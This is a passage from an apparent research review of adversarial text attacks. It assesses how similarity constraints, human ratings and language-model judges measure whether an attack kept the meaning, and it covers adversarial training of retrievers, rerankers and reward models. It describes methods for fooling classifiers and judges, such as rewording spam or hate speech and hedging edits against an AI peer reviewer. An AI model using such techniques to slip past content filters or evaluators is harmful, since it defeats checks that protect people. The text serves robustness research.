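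This design can be expected to miss some changes in meaning. In its basic form, fastText averages word vectors and ignores their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would get the same vector. The classifiers also aren't trained to separate words that don't affect their labels, such as "seven" and "eight". Herel and colleagues saw a similar problem when a classifier trained to tell formal English from slang made SPE worse, because it placed synonyms and antonyms close together.

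### Real attack success

Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler with each of three constraints and showed people 100 texts from successful attacks for each combination of constraint and dataset. Their "real attack success rate" multiplies the ordinary success rate by the share of those texts that people judged to keep the meaning. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler with USE succeeded on 96.4% of reviews, but people judged that only 43% of the texts they saw kept the meaning, so the real rate is 41.5%.

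| Dataset | Real success: SPE | USE | BERTScore | Texts people accepted: SPE | USE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 30.7% | 20.4% | 18.6% | 45% | 27% | 29% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 45.9% | 27.0% | 37.5% | 70% | 39% | 57% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 61.4% | 41.5% | 38.9% | 69% | 43% | 42% |
| Yelp | 36.7% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 42% | 8% | 8% |

The reported gain of 1.2 to 5.1 times is the range of ratios in this table. The largest comes from Yelp (36.7 divided by 7.2), and the smallest from SPE against BERTScore on hate speech (45.9 divided by 37.5). The hate speech result is weak evidence because, with 100 texts each, a difference between 70% and 57% could plausibly be chance, while the Yelp difference is far too large to be chance.

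SPE is better than the other two constraints here, but more than half of its successful texts on Yelp and on offensive tweets still failed the human check. Under TFAdjusted, which adds a strict word limit and a grammar check, people accepted 55% to 94% of SPE's texts, but the ordinary success rate dropped to between 8% and 13%.

Five annotators, all native speakers or certified at the highest level of English, judged whether the two texts had "similar meaning" and were told to ignore typos and grammar. Morris and colleagues had blamed the word "similar" for TextFooler's high 2019 ratings. The threshold for validity was also lenient, an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. The same threshold applied to all three constraints, so it affects the absolute rates more than the comparison.

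### Overlap with the victim models

SPE's advantage may come partly from training on the same tasks as the victim models. It contains a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, and one victim is a RoBERTa classifier for Yelp reviews. It also contains a classifier trained on SST-2, whose sentences come from the same collection of film reviews as the Rotten Tomatoes sentences that another victim classifies. The researchers also chose SPE's seven classifiers using 400 rated texts from Morris and colleagues' study, and most of those texts came from TextFooler attacks on film and Yelp reviews.

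A constraint that shares the victim's task can catch false successes, but it can also hide real errors. In sentiment attacks, most false successes come from swaps that reverse the review's sentiment, which a sentiment classifier is well placed to catch. But if "unpredictable" misleads both the victim and SPE's film-review classifier, SPE's vector moves and the constraint blocks the text, so the attack never counts a mistake that any reader would recognise.

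The results only partly fit the idea that overlap explains the gain. The advantage is largest on Yelp, but it is no larger on Rotten Tomatoes than on the tweets, even though SPE had no classifier for hate speech or offensive language. A test on news topics or question answering, where sentiment is irrelevant, would be more informative. The study also did not include attacks on SPE itself.

The comparison also tests each constraint at only one level of strictness. TextFooler's ordinary success rate was lower with SPE than with USE on all four datasets, so SPE may have been the stricter test. Running all three constraints at many thresholds, as Morris did to compute ACCS, would distinguish the effect of a better encoder from that of a stricter threshold. The real success rate is useful whichever encoder is better, because it corrects the ordinary success rate with human judgement and works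 with any constraint.

### Retraining an encoder on negation and hedging

Truong and colleagues retrained an existing encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, in 2025. Starting from ordinary sentences, they had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions of each and two hedged versions, which add doubt with words such as "reportedly". After filtering, 31,000 sentences gave 248,000 triples of an original q, a hedged version p⁺ and a negated version p⁻. For a single triple, the training loss is

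L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + e^sim(q, p⁻)) ],

where sim is the cosine. If the hedged version scores 0.8 and the negated one 0.9, the loss is 0.74. If training lowers the negated score to 0.4, the loss drops to 0.51. The encoder therefore learns to move negated sentences away from the original and hedged ones towards it.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 54.2 |
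| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |

The last three rows are parts of the general average. That average hardly changed, but scores fell on sentence similarity, the task closest to what a constraint does, and fell further on retrieval. In one of the negation tests, the encoder must rank two contrasting documents correctly for each of two queries. Random guessing scores 25%, the original encoder scored 8.1%, and the retrained one scored 40.6%.

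Training a model to treat hedged sentences as near-equivalents of the originals could create a new weakness. The list of hedging words given to GPT-3.5 includes "unclear", "doubtful" and "not convincing". An attack on an AI peer reviewer could change "the method improves accuracy" to "the method possibly improves accuracy". This edit changes the scientific claim, but the training may raise its similarity score. The effect isn't uniform, since the similarity between "Global warming is real" and a sentence denying that there is enough evidence for it fell from 0.72 to 0.58.

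Truong and colleagues didn't use the encoder in an attack or search for texts that fool it. They mainly tested negation, exclusion and certainty, so their results don't show how the encoder handles wrong numbers, wrong names or swapped roles.

They also gave two of the tests to a language model, Llama-3-8B, as a choice between two documents. Without any retraining, it scored 74% on the ranking test just described. But its numerical ratings of the similarity between two sentences had a correlation of 0.44 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for the much smaller retrained encoder. Choosing the better of two texts seems easier for such a model than giving a reliable score, which a threshold requires.

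### A language model that rates similarity from 1 to 10

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) replaces BERTScore and USE with a language model as the similarity constraint. Its main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses one model to explain why the victim model gave its answer, write instructions for changing the text, carry them out, and rate the result's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack succeeds if the victim's answer changes and the rating is at least 7 with GPT-4o, or at least 6 with Llama-3-70B. Otherwise, the attack feeds the ratings back to the model and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

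They illustrate the reason for the change with two sentences that have opposite meanings. One describes a project as "a complete success" that beat expectations, and the other describes it as "a complete failure" that fell short of them. BERTScore gives the pair an F1 of 0.964 and USE gives it a cosine of 0.819, while GPT-4o correctly rates it 1 out of 10.

Sultana and colleagues' second example is less convincing. A spam message tells the recipient to ring a number about an important customer service announcement. The rewritten version says that billing has changed, mentions a subscription that began on 1 February and asks the recipient to ring the same number to confirm some details. The pair scores 0.829 on BERTScore and 0.287 on USE, and they consider the USE score too low. But the rewrite invents the billing change, the subscription and the date, so the two messages mean different things.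 They do share a purpose, which may be enough for a spammer.

The choice of threshold made little difference to the attack's success in most cases.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, at least 5 | GPT-4o, at least 7 | Llama-3-70B, at least 5 | Llama-3-70B, at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
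| Fake news | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

Sultana and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack is robust. It could equally mean that the constraint filters very little. Llama never gave a rating of 3, 4 or 5, so any threshold from 3 to 6 would accept the same texts. In two cases, GPT-4o's success rate was higher at the stricter threshold, which Sultana and colleagues attribute to variation between runs. That variation is considerable. For toxic comments with GPT-4o at a threshold of 7, the success rate is 75% in the attack's main results but 69% in this comparison.

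### When the two kinds of score disagree

Sultana and colleagues also computed BERTScore and USE for their altered texts, so the three scores can be compared directly.

| Model and dataset | BERTScore F1 | USE cosine | Model's own rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SMS spam | 0.85 | 0.50 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o, hate speech | 0.89 | 0.52 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.46 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o, fake news | 0.88 | 0.65 | 8.3 |
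| Llama-3-70B, SMS spam | 0.84 | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3-70B, hate speech | 0.80 | 0.10 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, toxic comments | 0.82 | 0.27 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, fake news | 0.89 | 0.69 | 8.0 |

The texts were rated as close to their originals, but many are not close by USE similarity. None of the USE averages is near TextFooler's threshold of 0.878. If the BERTScore values are unrescaled and come from RoBERTa-large, several are no higher than the average for random pairs of sentences. The attack kept only texts that its own judge rated highly, so the high ratings are not independent evidence of quality.

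The published examples suggest that the judge often accepts changes in meaning that it should reject. In one, the attack replaces an insulting word for a woman in a tweet with "this person", so a classifier that no longer labels the tweet offensive may well be right. GPT-4o wrote the instructions for this attack, which are to keep the meaning but remove "any hateful or offensive language", the content the classifier is supposed to detect. In a fake-news example, the attack changes a claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it.

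Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that altered hate speech was often less aggressive, that some fake-news items contained invented scenarios but still got high ratings, and that Llama gave high ratings to texts containing only fragments of the original. They base these observations on their own reading of the outputs and give no human ratings, so nobody knows what share of the tweets counted as successes in the 97% rate for hate speech are no longer hateful.

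### A judge outside the search

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a synonym attack for cases where the attacker sees only the victim model's label and can send few queries. During its search, the attack tries to raise USE similarity, among other quantities. GPT-4o then classifies each altered text, and the "consistency rate" is the share of texts to which it gives the original label. The table covers attacks on BERT with the smallest number of queries.

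| Attack | AG News: USE | Label kept | Rotten Tomatoes: USE | Label kept | Yelp: USE | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 0.67 | 79.0% | 0.72 | 60.6% | 0.69 | 92.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 0.79 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 66.1% | 0.86 | 93.0% |
| LeapAttack | 0.73 | 75.5% | 0.77 | 65.5% | 0.80 | 92.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 0.72 | 73.2% | 0.76 | 62.4% | 0.79 | 92.6% |
| LBA | 0.85 | 87.4% | 0.85 | 66.2% | 0.93 | 94.7% |
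| Unaltered texts | – | 89.4% | – | 91.5% | – | 98.4% |

LBA ranks first on both USE similarity and the share of labels kept, but the two measures otherwise agree poorly. A USE score of 0.85 corresponds to 87% of labels kept on AG News but only 66% on Rotten Tomatoes, while a score of 0.69 corresponds to 93% on Yelp. On AG News, HLA has the lowest similarity yet keeps more labels than two attacks with higher similarity. On Rotten Tomatoes, LBA has a much higher USE score than TextHoaxer but keeps almost the same share of labels.

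GPT-4o assigned the correct topic to 87% of LBA's news items but rated only 16% of them fully understandable. One published example changes a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks" service. The wording is unnatural, but the review is still clearly favourable, so a classifier that labels it negative is wrong.

People gave the original label about as often as GPT-4o did. Ten volunteers labelled 50 texts per attack, taken from a run with more queries than the one GPT-4o labelled. Depending on the attack, they gave the original label to 63% to 70% of the Rotten Tomatoes texts and 64% to 91% of the IMDB reviews. GPT-4o's ranges were 61% to 66% and 61% to 92%. With only 50 texts per attack, LBA's three-point lead over the next attack on Rotten Tomatoes could easily be chance.

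This agreement holds for texts built to fool BERT. Guo, Zhong and colleagues used the same kind of attack on a version of GPT-4o and changed its answer on 72% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences and 51% of Yelp reviews. A consistency rate from GPT-4o would be meaningless for those texts, because each one counts as a success only if GPT-4o changes its label. The judge has to be a different model from the victim, and preferably not just another version of it.

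### How closely people agree with a similarity judge

To check their language-model judge of equivalence, Sharma and colleagues had two annotators independently apply its instructions to 150 examples drawn from different attacks, models and datasets. The annotators' agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They rejected roughly 11% to 19% of the examples that the judge had accepted as equivalent.

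That false-acceptance rate is much lower than the one implied by people's verdicts on TextFooler's output, but these attacks reword questions for a language model, whereas TextFooler swaps words in reviews. The rate also comes from a mixed sample, and as with any constraint, it could be higher among an attack's final successes.

Cost limits which attacks can use such judges. Dynamic Deceptor costs about seven cents per input with GPT-4o, for at most nine or so versions of each text. A word-swap attack that tries 50 replacements for each of 20 words has 1,000 versions to check. That favours the arrangement Sharma and colleagues used, in which a cheap encoder filters the versions first and the language model judges only those that pass.

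### Training scorers on attacks

Another option is to keep the scoring model and train it on the attacks that fool it. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried this on dense retrievers, rerankers and reward models. A dense retriever compares a query and a passage by the cosine between their vectors, just as a USE constraint compares two texts. A reranker processes the query and passage together. A reward model rates a chatbot's responses and provides the training signal for other models.

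For most attacks, the training alters a text x slightly to get x′ and adds a penalty if the score s rises:

penalty = max(0, s(x′) − s(x))².

Other versions add small perturbations to the word vectors or train the model to give paraphrases equal scores. The combined version uses four methods but leaves out the paraphrase training, which helped little.

The tests then searched for edits that moved an irrelevant passage to first place or a rejected response above the preferred one, trying up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps. Inserting sentences counted as a success if it raised a good text's score at all. The table gives success rates before and after combined training.

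| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, deleted and swapped words | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by gradients | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |
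| Query inserted | 4.3% → 1.3% | 3.1% → 0.03% | – |

Training made attacks slower more often than it stopped them. Attacks using swaps proposed by a language model, as in BAE and BERT-Attack, still fooled the retriever every time but needed an average of 44 edits instead of 34. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller search would have made the models look much more robust than they are. Training changed average performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, raising it for retrievers and rerankers and lowering it for reward models.

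Training against one kind of attack protected unevenly against others. Training on typos also helped against both kinds of word swap in all three model types. Training on inserted sentences made reward models more resistant to typos and swaps, but it had little effect on retrievers and made rerankers slightly easier to fool. Training on word swaps did little against inserted text. Each model was trained separately, so the results are about which methods work across model types and don't show that robustness transfers from one model to another.

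The retriever is the closest match to a similarity constraint, and its results are the worst. A constraint would be easier to fool in one respect, because the attack starts from the original text, which has a perfect score, and only has to stay above the threshold. A limit on the number of edits would help, since few word-swap attacks change 44 words. The training objective is also wrong for a constraint, because the penalty is zero as long as the altered text scores no higher than the original. A model could therefore give a sentence with an added "not" the same score as the original without being penalized.

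### Checking the checker

Every replacement in this section except the human ratings is another learned model, so the doubt about USE and BERTScore applies to it too. A third model could check the second, but it would be open to the same doubt. Studies of language-model judges in related tasks give little reason to exempt them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared 10 judge models under attack and found no model family that was robust throughout. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges of harmful content with human labels and found them close to chance on texts produced by attacks. Much of the reported success of some popular attacks came from the judge's mistakes. Those judges assess harm rather than similarity, but the selection effect is the same as in a text attack.

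One option is to attack the new constraint directly with existing tools. Morris's antonym search needs only a number to maximise, so it would work with an entailment probability, an SPE cosine or a rating from 1 to 10. The search should also try negations, changed numbers and swapped roles, since a model trained on one kind of change may miss another.

The other requirement is that people check a sample of the attack's final successes, rather than ordinary pairs of texts. If about half of the successful texts are valid, checking 100 of them estimates the valid share to within 10 percentage points, and checking 400 estimates it to within five. If people find nothing wrong in 100 texts, the true share of invalid ones could still be 3%. Samples of this size are feasible. In 2020, Morris and colleagues had ten people rate each of 400 texts.
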